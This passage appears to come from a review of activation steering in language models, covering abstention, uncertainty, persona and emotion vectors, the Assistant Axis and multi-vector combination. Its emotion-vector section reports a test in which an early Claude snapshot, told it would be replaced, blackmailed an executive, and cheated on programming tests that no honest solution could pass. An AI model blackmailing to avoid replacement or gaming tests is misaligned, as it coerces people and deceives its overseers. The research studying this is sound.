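Each direction is a difference in means over 64 pairs, scaled to length 1. The team tested each direction on 128 new pairs, with three answers to each question, and counted how often the model abstained when it should and how often it abstained on answerable questions. Adding a direction at strength 16 in some middle layers increased abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about unknown entities. Abstention on harmful requests could not increase because the unsteered model already refused all of them. Steering also increased abstention on answerable questions for all three reasons to abstain (ambiguity, unknown entities and harm). At strength 32, more than 10% of responses broke down in some settings.

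Directions built from matched templates had consistently larger effects than those built from separate datasets, and random directions had no clear effect. The judge model recorded only whether the model abstained, so the experiment did not measure whether the remaining answers were more accurate.

The three directions had cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 with each other, so a push of 16 along one moves the activation by at most about 3 along another. That may still be enough to change the model's answers, because the team saw effects even at small strengths. When they subtracted the harm direction and asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model named a made-up actress. Without steering, it had not recalled any such character. Weakening refusal so that a model stops rejecting harmless questions could therefore also make it invent more facts.

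*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger overlap. Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety shared a dominant direction, and features specific to each reason emerged sharply only in the final layers. The two studies used different models and contrasts, and Son and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their models on both kinds of refusal. Developers probably have to measure in each model how far they can separate the two controls.

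An abstention direction may also represent the wording of an abstention rather than whether the model knows the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all the abstentions studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) began with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff in 2023. The paper's probe largely detected that the model was about to write this phrase. Adding such a direction might produce the phrase whether or not the model knew the answer.

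### Counting right, wrong and withheld answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After steering, it gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors, all questions | Errors, attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| After | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 29% |

After steering, 29% of the answers the model gives are still wrong, and it gives 10 fewer right answers than before, though a developer could truthfully report that steering had halved the error rate.

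Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, the total is 60 − 40c before steering and 50 − 20c after it. Steering pays when

50 − 20c > 60 − 40c

which means c must be greater than 0.5. A wrong answer has to cost more than half of what a right answer is worth. For a pub quiz with no penalty for guessing, the steered model is worse. For questions about drug doses, it is probably much better.

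The break-even penalty is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided, here 10/20. A low value means that the control mostly withholds wrong answers.

### Steering expressed uncertainty

A model can hedge instead of answering flatly or not answering. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, extracted a direction for how doubtful an answer sounds. They took the difference in mean activations, at the last token of the question, between questions the model answered with a lot of doubt and questions it answered with little.

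Adding this direction everywhere would make the model hedge on things it knows. In a small example from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), strengthening a set of uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B changed "can" to "could" in a statement about someone starting a fire with kindling. Ji and colleagues instead set the strength separately for each question.

1. Sample several answers and group those that mean the same thing.
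2. Compute the semantic entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split five and five, it is 0.69.
3. Have a judge model score how uncertain the answers sound.
4. Rescale the entropy and subtract the score for expressed uncertainty. The difference is the strength, α, with a minimum of zero and a fixed maximum.
5. If a detector flags the answer as a likely hallucination, steer with that strength.

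The method steers a model strongly towards expressing doubt when the model gives conflicting answers in a confident tone, and does not steer it when its tone already matches its uncertainty.

The team tested this on three sets of short factual questions. They report that confident hallucinations fell by about 30% on average, but this measure excludes wrong answers that now carry a hedge. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of questions, while all errors fell from 32.4% to 25.7%. The 3.4-point difference between the final rates is hedged wrong answers, and how much the hedge helps depends on whether the user takes it seriously.

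Random vectors also helped when the team applied them to the same flagged answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama's rate of confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with a random vector and to 19.0% with the real one, so most of the improvement did not depend on the direction. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with a random vector and to 26.2% with the real one, which is much better evidence that the direction matters.

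Sampling several answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried predicting both kinds of uncertainty with probes on the question's last token, which needs no extra samples. On PopQA, a third set of factual questions, this reduced confident errors only from 33.7% to 29.7%, while the full method reduced them to 21.6%.

### Steering confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B's confidence in its answers rather than its tone. They gave the model 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt told the model to abstain if no answer was clearly correct, although every question had a correct answer among the four.

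They built the vector by comparing two sets of 25 questions, one where the model strongly preferred its answer over abstaining and one where it preferred its answer only weakly. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the contrast reflected confidence rather than accuracy. They then scaled the vector to at most 6% of the activation's length and added or subtracted it at the last token of the prompt.

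The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when its confidence was steered down as far as was tested, and on 7.0% when its confidence was steered up. Most of this difference came from moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers. Accuracy on attempted questions changed only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The next table applies the same accounting to both studies. The Gemma row shows the change from the strongest upward push to the strongest downward push, with right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates. The other rows compare Ji and colleagues' models before and after steering, averaged over their three datasets.

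| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors, attempted answers | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% → 46.4% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 40% → 36% | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3% → 43.4% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 51% → 45% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% → 34.9% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 57% → 55% | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.1% → 62.9% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 32% → 30% | 0.44 |
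| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9% → 19.8% | 43.1% → 13.7% | 7.0% → 66.5% | 46% → 41% | 1.02 |

The error rate on attempted answers fell by about as much in Gemma as in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral. But Gemma lost about one right answer for every wrong answer avoided, compared with one for every three in Llama-3.1-8B and one for every six in Mistral.

Part of this gap comes from the size of the change. A model that abstains on two thirds of the questions has to give up many good answers, whereas one that abstains on only a few more can give up only its worst answers. Kumaran and colleagues were also testing whether confidence causes abstention, not trying to reduce hallucination. But they applied the same steering to every question, which is a plausible reason for the poor selectivity. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, raises the same concern about uniform abstention steering.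 Its gated version sets the steering strength using abstention-related features in the model's activations.

### Telling better answers from fewer answers

The simplest way to check whether steering helps a model recall more facts is to count its right answers out of all the questions asked. This count fell from 60 to 50 in the invented example, so steering did not improve recall there. It also fell in every row of the table above. An intervention that improved recall would raise the count, or at least raise it when the model has to give its best guess on every question.

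A control can still be useful if the answers it withholds are mostly wrong ones. A developer can test this by comparing it with abstaining at random. Removing 30 of the original 100 answers at random would leave about 42 right and 28 wrong. Errors would fall from 40% to 28% of all questions, but 40% of the attempted answers would still be wrong. The steered model does better, with 50 right and 20 wrong, while perfect selection would leave 60 right and 10 wrong.

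About 49% of the answers that Gemma stopped giving were wrong, compared with 46% of all the answers it attempted under the strongest push towards confidence, so the steering did barely better than withholding answers at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 76% of the withheld answers were wrong, against an original error rate of 40%, so the steering was fairly good at withholding wrong answers.

Random abstention is a weak baseline, though. A developer could also leave the model unsteered and withhold the 30 answers with the highest semantic entropy, or every answer that a hallucination detector flags. If steering does no better than these methods at the same number of attempts, the benefit comes from the detector, and the vector only changes how the model declines or hedges.

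The test set also needs some questions that have no answer, such as the one about *Starlight Reverie*, scored separately from the ordinary questions. Abstaining is the correct response to these, so a combined score can make a model that abstains on everything look well calibrated.

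## Adjusting tone and character

Researchers mostly use another model to score how a model sounds, because this is partly a matter of taste and, unlike a fact, can't be checked against an answer key. They also use words like "tone" and "persona" for several qualities that need different tests.

### Tone, social behaviour and character

Surface tone is how an answer is worded, such as whether it is concise, casual or sounds like an expert wrote it. A program can measure some of this by counting words or emojis, but measuring formality and similar qualities usually requires a judge model.

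Social behaviour is how the model treats the user, including warmth, bluntness and sycophancy. A judge can't score sycophancy from the wording alone, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. The test therefore needs users who claim things that are probably false. As with refusal, it also needs a second measure, because a model that contradicts every user would show no sycophancy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) scored harshness alongside sycophancy.

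Character here means how far the model stays in its role as an AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models questions such as "What is your name?" A judge model then classified whether each model answered as the assistant, a human, some other entity or a mystical voice.

### Steering with persona vectors

Besides evil, sycophancy and hallucination, Anthropic tried persona vectors for politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of steering on many more traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 and averaged the rise in the judge's score, out of 100, over all the layers they tried. In Qwen3-8B, hyperbole rose by 42 points, impoliteness by 41 and hallucination by 39. In gpt-oss-20b, hyperbole rose by 46 and sycophancy by 33. Steering only at the best layer would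 probably produce larger increases, because the averages include layers where steering does little.

Stronger steering also made the answers less consistent. Across 22 traits in Qwen3-8B, the average standard deviation of scores at a given setting rose from 12 points without steering to 17 at a strength of 2.5. A developer who sets average sycophancy to 30 would still get some answers well above that.

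When Anthropic subtracted persona vectors, the model lost some general ability, as measured by MMLU scores. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning instead caused little or no loss. If Wolf and colleagues are right that the damage grows with the square of the strength, a mild change of tone should do much less damage than removing a trait altogether.

Developers can also use persona vectors to predict when an answer will show a trait. Anthropic found that a model's activations moved along the trait's vector before the model began such an answer. A developer could therefore subtract the sycophancy vector only when the activations are far along it, as conditional steering does for refusal.

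### Which traits steering can bring out

Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits into three groups. A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering, and steering raises its score by no more than 10 points. A steerable trait starts below 70 and rises by at least 10 points. An intractable trait starts below 70 and barely rises, or the method produces no usable vector for it.

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
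|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

(The second row leaves out evil for gpt-oss-20b, which refused to produce the examples.)

Most of the natural traits are ones that developers train for. Both models were already empathetic, trustworthy, patient and goal-oriented. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the therapist traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. Steering had its largest effects on traits that developers would rarely want to increase, such as exaggeration, rudeness and flattery.

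This is less discouraging than it looks, because most developers want less flattery. But Zeng and colleagues tested only positive strengths, so their results don't show how well subtracting a direction works. The same gap affects traits that models already have. A model that scores 95 for loquacity can gain at most 5 points, so loquacity counts as "natural" whether or not steering could reduce it. Loquacity was natural in Qwen3-8B, so a developer who wants concise answers has to steer against the model's default, which the audit didn't test.

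Steering moved some traits the wrong way. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by an average of 27 points. The evil vector that Zeng and colleagues transferred from a fine-tuned variant did work in gpt-oss-20b, with an average score of 62 at the best setting. The standard deviation was 44, close to the largest possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. In some of the failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course.

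The audit has weaknesses. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so that model scored its own answers. Changing the 10-point threshold to 5 or 15 moved as many as ten traits per model into another group. Zeng and colleagues also did not test random vectors. Adding a random vector is unlikely to raise hyperbole by 40 points, but it might explain some of the smaller gains.

They conclude that persona vectors are more useful for showing what training has done to a model than for adjusting its traits. Scoring the unsteered model on 20 to 40 prompts correctly predicted the group of 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, so it makes sense for developers to run this smaller test before a full sweep.

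### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied the whole range of characters a model can play, rather than one trait at a time. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They listed 275 roles, including gamer, jester and oracle, and used a language model to write five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.
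3. A judge model labelled each answer as full role-play, partial role-play or none, and the team discarded the last group.
4. The team averaged the middle layer's activations over the remaining answers to get role vectors. Full and partial role-play got separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463.
5. They ran principal component analysis on those vectors.

Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between roles, a small number for activations that contain thousands of numbers. These components describe differences between characters, and they accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the replies.

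The leading component was much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were at the other. The models' default answers were almost at the evaluator end of this component but well inside the range on the next nine, so the leading component seems to measure how much the model is acting as its usual self.

The team then built a direction for this directly, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is a difference in means, the average activation over default answers minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. They recommend this method for replications because the leading component of another model might be something else.

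Steering along the axis changed the identities the models adopted. Without steering, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen when told to act as a debugger. When the team steered it away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

The axis also affects safety. The team tried 1,100 prompts that told the models to play a character likely to help with something harmful. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the harmful question alone. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the harmful answers considerably, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless. Outright refusals rose slightly in some models.

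Some of this probably comes from pre-training. The team added the axis to base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have had no assistant training, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Adding the axis led to completions that described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

### Drift during conversations

A model can move away from the Assistant's end of the axis even when no one is trying to move it. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

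The latest message seems to matter more than the slow build-up that the word "drift" suggests. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant. Models moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures, demanded that the model describe its own experience, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice.

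In one test, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered a series of unethical questions. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the normal range, and it then refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport. A developer worried about drift might therefore be able to reduce it by changing the conversation instead of the activations.

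Distance from the Assistant does not by itself make an answer harmful. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, a model's position on the axis correlated moderately with its later rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). Models near the Assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers.

### Activation capping

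Adding the axis at a fixed strength would push every answer, including those already at the Assistant's end. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position along it that the developer allows. Suppose v = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 3. An activation of (5, 4, 2) is above the minimum, so the second term is zero and nothing changes. An activation of (1, 4, 2) falls short by 2, so the formula moves it by exactly that amount along v, to (3, 4, 2).

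To choose τ, the team recorded where in-role and out-of-role answers fell along the axis and tried several percentiles. The 25th worked best. It is close to the average for default answers, so if default activations spread evenly around their average, about half of them would fall below the minimum and get a small push. The team also had to cap several layers at once, using layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

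Capping cut the rate of harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% in both models. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised scores slightly.

These results are good, but if unsteered models give harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, a 60% cut still leaves about 26% to 35%. The team also chose the layers and the minimum by their scores on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. None of the four capability tests measures over-refusal or creative writing. Capping might make a model's creative writing duller, since a request for an author's voice is one of the things that moves a model along the axis.

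The team also replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. The unsteered replies called the user a pioneer, while the capped replies were more hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama's unsteered replies endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, the replies acknowledged signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The users were simulated, and replaying fixed messages can't show how a real person would have reacted to the better answers.

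### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most steering experiments use fairly small open-weight models, but Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, could steer Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce confounds, they then removed from each resulting vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

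They report steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation, so at 0.05 the added vector is 5% of that length. They say that the vectors represent concepts of emotions and are not evidence that the model feels anything.

In one test, the model runs a company's email as an assistant called Alex. It learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early snapshot of the model because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

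| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" (0.05) | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" (0.05) | 0% |
| Towards "calm" (0.05) | 0% |
| Away from "calm" (0.05) | 66% |

Pushes of equal size had opposite effects, so disturbing the model does not alone explain this. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, which means the effect did not depend simply on whether an emotion was pleasant. "Angry" increased blackmail at first, but at higher strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead of bargaining. The blackmail rate then fell, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who tracked only that rate.

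The team found a similar pattern in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they raised the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the model went from cheating in about 5% of attempts to about 70%. The same increase for "calm" reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

In one example, the model steered towards desperation cheated while writing in its ordinary, professional style, with no signs of strong emotion in the transcript. Steering away from calm did produce visible signs, including outbursts in capital letters. Changing an emotion vector can therefore alter what a model does without changing its tone, so tone is a poor way to check the vector's effects.

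Steering Claude towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. Steering towards "calm", which prevented blackmail, would therefore also make this model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

### Changing tone without changing substance

Surface style looks easiest to separate from content. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, developed a control for styles that the prompt has already asked for. They train a classifier to tell prompts with the style instruction from prompts without it, remove the direction it uses, and train another on what remains. They stop when a classifier can do no better than guessing. The removed directions together make up the persona part of an activation, and the rest is content. During generation they compute

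h′ = h(content) + β · h(persona)

Setting β = 1 changes nothing, β = 0 removes the persona part, and β = 2 doubles it. For example, if the persona part of the activation (3, 4) is the first number, doubling it gives (6, 4). Unlike ordinary addition, this scaling changes an activation more when the style is already strong.

On mathematics questions in Llama 3 8B, steering changed style much more than behaviour. Turning the control down reduced the emoji score by 54%, and turning it up raised the score by 71%. The corresponding changes were 12% and 6% for a frustrated manner, and 4% and 1% for refusal.

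Malik and ElSherief then tested directions derived from one set of mathematics problems on other tasks. For a persona that answers in Chinese, the control kept 85% of its range on a second set of problems, and accuracy fell by only 0.014, compared with 0.128 for difference in means. This is good evidence that some styles can change without much harm to the answer. The emoji control's loss of 0.006 on general instructions is weaker evidence, because the control had lost 77% of its range there, and a control that barely works will rarely damage the content.

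Steering toward an expert tone is riskier. Lu and colleagues steered the model's identity rather than its vocabulary, and the results included Alex Carter's ten years of invented experience and a claim by Qwen, in the role of an economist, to have been born in São Paulo. A vector built from examples of experts talking could easily pick up both identity and vocabulary, so the model would sound more convincing while making up more facts. Contrast pairs that give the same facts in expert and plain language, with no speaker describing themselves, should reduce this risk.

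Warmth is the hardest trait to adjust because increasing it can change the model's advice as well as its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude with a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. By default, the model suggested coincidence and proposed that the user test the belief by painting something specific, dating it and having a witness seal it. With the "loving" vector at 0.1, the model called the paintings a gift and no longer proposed the test. With the vector at −0.1, it still proposed the test but was somewhat less kind.

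A developer can check for this by asking the same questions with the tone control on and off, then scoring style and content separately. Questions with known answers would show whether accuracy fell, and questions about the model's background would show whether it invents credentials. A test of warmth should include many users who are confidently wrong, because a friendlier model may do just as well on neutral questions but still give in when a user insists.

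## Combining several directions into one set of controls

A developer with vectors for refusal, hallucination and tone will usually want to use them all at once. The simplest way is to add them together, each scaled by its own strength. The developer hopes that adjusting one strength will change only the corresponding behaviour.

### What K separate controls require

In linear algebra, K directions form a basis for the points they can reach together when each of those points corresponds to exactly one mixture of the directions. This is true whenever no direction is a mixture of the others. A few vectors with thousands of numbers each will almost always meet this condition, so meeting it is very little evidence that the directions will work well as controls.

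What matters is how each strength affects every behaviour. If the effects are roughly proportional to strength, four numbers describe a pair of controls:

change in refusal = m₁₁α₁ + m₁₂α₂

change in warmth = m₂₁α₁ + m₂₂α₂

Here α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the refusal and warmth vectors, m₁₂ is the change in refusal from one unit of the warmth vector, and m₂₁ is the change in warmth from one unit of the refusal vector. Ideally, m₁₂ and m₂₁ are both zero. Other values are often workable, because the developer can choose a target for each behaviour and solve for the strengths. But if both vectors change refusal and warmth in nearly the same ratio, the developer can separate the behaviours only with very large strengths whose effects mostly cancel.

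### Unequal lengths and overlapping directions

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured two geometric obstacles to plain sums in Llama-3.2-3B.

One problem with adding concept vectors together is that they differ in length. At layer 7, the longest vector among five character traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) had 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The gap was smaller deeper in the model, with a ratio of 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths of 2.8 and 1, their sum lies within 20 degrees of the longer one, so the shorter one has little effect on the sum's direction. Scaling every vector to length 1 fixes this, although vectors of equal length can still have very unequal effects on behaviour.

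The other obstacle is that the vectors are not at right angles. At layer 14, the directions for concise and expert tones had a cosine of −0.45, and those for casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46. If all four vectors have length 1, adding concise and expert at strength 1 each moves the activation by only 0.55 along each direction, while adding casual and empathetic moves it by 1.46 along each. Choosing another layer does not solve this, because the same pair of tones can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

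### Correcting for the overlap

Suppose a developer wants a more casual model that is no more empathetic than before. The developer adds a units of the casual direction and b units of the empathetic one, and wants the activation to move by 1 along casual and by 0 along empathetic. With a cosine of 0.46, this means

a + 0.46b = 1

0.46a + b = 0

The second equation gives b = −0.46a. Substituting this into the first gives a(1 − 0.46²) = 1, so a is 1.27 and b is −0.58. The combined push has a length of 1.13, which is 13% longer than a push of 1 along the casual direction alone.

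In general, the corrected push has to be 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the uncorrected one, where c is the cosine between the two directions. The increase is small at a cosine of 0.46, about 1.13 times, but large when the directions are nearly the same. At a cosine of 0.9 the push has to be 2.3 times as long, and long pushes tend to damage the text.

Orthogonalizing the vectors gives exactly the same push as above, if we subtract from the casual direction the part that lies along the empathetic one and then rescale. With several vectors, orthogonalizing one after another makes the result depend on the order, because the first vector keeps its direction while later ones lose the part they share with it. Solving the equations for all the vectors together avoids this.

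The correction separates the activation's positions along two directions at one layer, but it does not guarantee that the behaviours will be separate. Later layers may still turn a push towards casual writing into warmer text, and the model may also represent empathy along other directions. Warmth may be part of what makes writing sound casual, in which case the correction removes some of the effect the developer wanted.

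### When plain sums work

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, report that adding and subtracting personality vectors has roughly the effect one would expect from the arithmetic. They used the Big Five, the standard set of traits in personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they extracted one vector for the high end and one for the low end from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then rewrote a personality questionnaire as scenarios and had another model score the steered model's answers.

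Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors produced high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

Feng and colleagues describe the ten vectors as approximately orthogonal, but those for "nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine similarity, and those for opposite ends of the same trait had strongly negative ones. The ten vectors are therefore closer to five controls. Some of these controls also have little range. The unsteered model scored 93.5 out of 100 for being dependable, and steering it towards "dependable" at a strength of 2 gave 92.7. Steering towards "self-interested" at the same strength raised the self-interested score from 7.7 to 20.8.

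Another version chooses a new mixture on each turn of a conversation. An extra pass through the model produces a strength between −2 and 2 for each trait, and the system adds the vectors whose strengths are above 0.5 or below −0.5. A judge preferred the result to the unsteered answer in 73% to 91% of comparisons across six models. This comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from mixing vectors, since one well-chosen vector might do nearly as well.

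In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots found that adding several vectors together at a single point in the model was largely unsuccessful. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suspected that poor choices of layer and strength had caused this. They scaled every vector to length 1 and added each at the layer where it worked best alone. Vectors for the language of the answer worked best at early layers, while those for conciseness and for weakening refusal worked best at middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

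The experiments used two Llama models and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The scores for each attribute and for relevance were combined with a harmonic mean, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

Steering for language and weaker refusal together beat written instructions in all four models. Steering for all three attributes also beat instructions, though results varied more between languages. Instructions were easy to beat in both tests because the models often refused anyway. Language plus conciseness is closer to what most developers need, and steering for that pair generally did worse than instructions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to explain how vaccines work and what herd immunity is. Kang and colleagues present its very short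 German answer as a success, but it left out herd immunity.

The language and refusal vectors were almost orthogonal at every layer, while the language and conciseness vectors had a slight positive correlation at late layers. Kang and colleagues therefore conjecture that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to combine well. The evidence is at most suggestive, because all the cosines between different attributes were close to zero, leaving little variation that could explain the results, and the correlation appeared at later layers than the ones they steered. Even if the conjecture is true, nearly orthogonal vectors might still combine poorly.

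### Learned combinations and a shared rotation

Other methods learn how to combine attributes. MAT-STEER, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, trains a gate for each attribute that sets how strongly its vector applies to each token. The training also pushes the vectors to be orthogonal. K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues published the same year, trains one small neural network to detect all the attributes from an activation. The method then shifts the activation in the direction that most increases the network's scores for the desired attributes. Both methods can capture interactions that a fixed sum of vectors misses, but they need more training to add a new attribute.

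ORBIT needs no training and extends Vu and Nguyen's rotation method to several attributes at once. The rotation changes an activation's direction but not its length.

1. Build a plane for each attribute. Its first axis is the difference in means, and its second is the main way in which the contrast pairs vary beyond that.
2. Merge the planes into one shared subspace, which has at most 2K dimensions.
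3. For each new token, measure the activation's position along each attribute's first axis. If the position is negative, the attribute's gate equals the size of the shortfall. Otherwise the gate is zero.
4. Add up the first axes, weighted by their gates, to get a target direction. If every gate is zero, leave the token alone.
5. Rotate the part of the activation inside the shared subspace so that it points at the target, and keep the rest unchanged.
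6. Optionally, add a further push, called the boost, for the attributes whose gates are open.

Suppose the first two numbers of an activation measure two attributes. This example leaves out the second axes and the boost. An activation of (−3, −4, 2) has gates of 3 and 4, so the target is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The part of the activation inside the subspace has length 5. Pointing that part along the target at the same length gives (3, 4, 2), which makes both attributes positive.

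The method works less well when only one attribute needs correcting. At (−3, 4, 2), only the first gate opens, so the target is (1, 0, 0). The published pseudocode then gives (5, 0, 2), which reduces the second attribute's score from 4 to 0 even though it needed no correction. The paper's description allows rotating only in the first attribute's plane in such cases, which would avoid this loss.

ORBIT also does not let developers set a separate strength for each of the K attributes. They can choose whether to raise or suppress each one, but they set a single boost strength for the whole combination, so they cannot ask for a lot of casualness and a little empathy.

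### ORBIT with one, two and three attributes

Ghasemi and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the five traits listed earlier and on five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. They steered each attribute alone and in every pair and set of three. GPT-4o-Mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for the targeted attributes. The table shows the average scores across the three models.

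| Attributes steered | Unsteered | Plain sum | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.92 | 6.14 | 4.28 | 6.43 |
| 2 tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 4.95 | 6.16 |
| 3 tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.03 | 5.68 |
| 1 trait | 1.37 | 2.59 | 1.72 | 3.46 |
| 2 traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 3.61 |
| 3 traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 3.59 |

ORBIT kept most of its gain on traits when it combined several, scoring 2.1 points above the unsteered model with one trait and 1.7 with three. On tones, the gain fell from 2.5 points to 0.5, about the same as from simply adding the directions together. This is unsurprising because some tones conflict. For example, there is a limit to how concise and expert an answer can be at the same time.

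The average unsteered score rises from 3.92 to 5.20 across the singles, pairs and triples. It should barely change, because each tone appears equally often in all three. The judge probably scores differently when it rates several attributes together, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

An average can also hide a fall in one attribute when another rises. To detect this, Ghasemi and colleagues take the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes and make it negative unless every attribute improves. Changes of +4 and +1 give a score of 2, while +4 and −1 give −2. ORBIT's average was positive in all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of attributes. However, it was only 0.02 with three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, where the weakest tone fell by an average of 0.99 points, the same as with a plain sum.

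The share of targeted attributes that improved is easier to interpret. When three tones were targeted, ORBIT improved 39% to 48% of them, depending on the model, compared with 35% to 40% for plain sums. When three traits were targeted, it improved 58% to 72%, compared with 28% to 58%. These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives lower ones for some settings. A developer who sets three tone controls this way should expect more than half of them to have no effect or the opposite of the intended effect on a typical answer.

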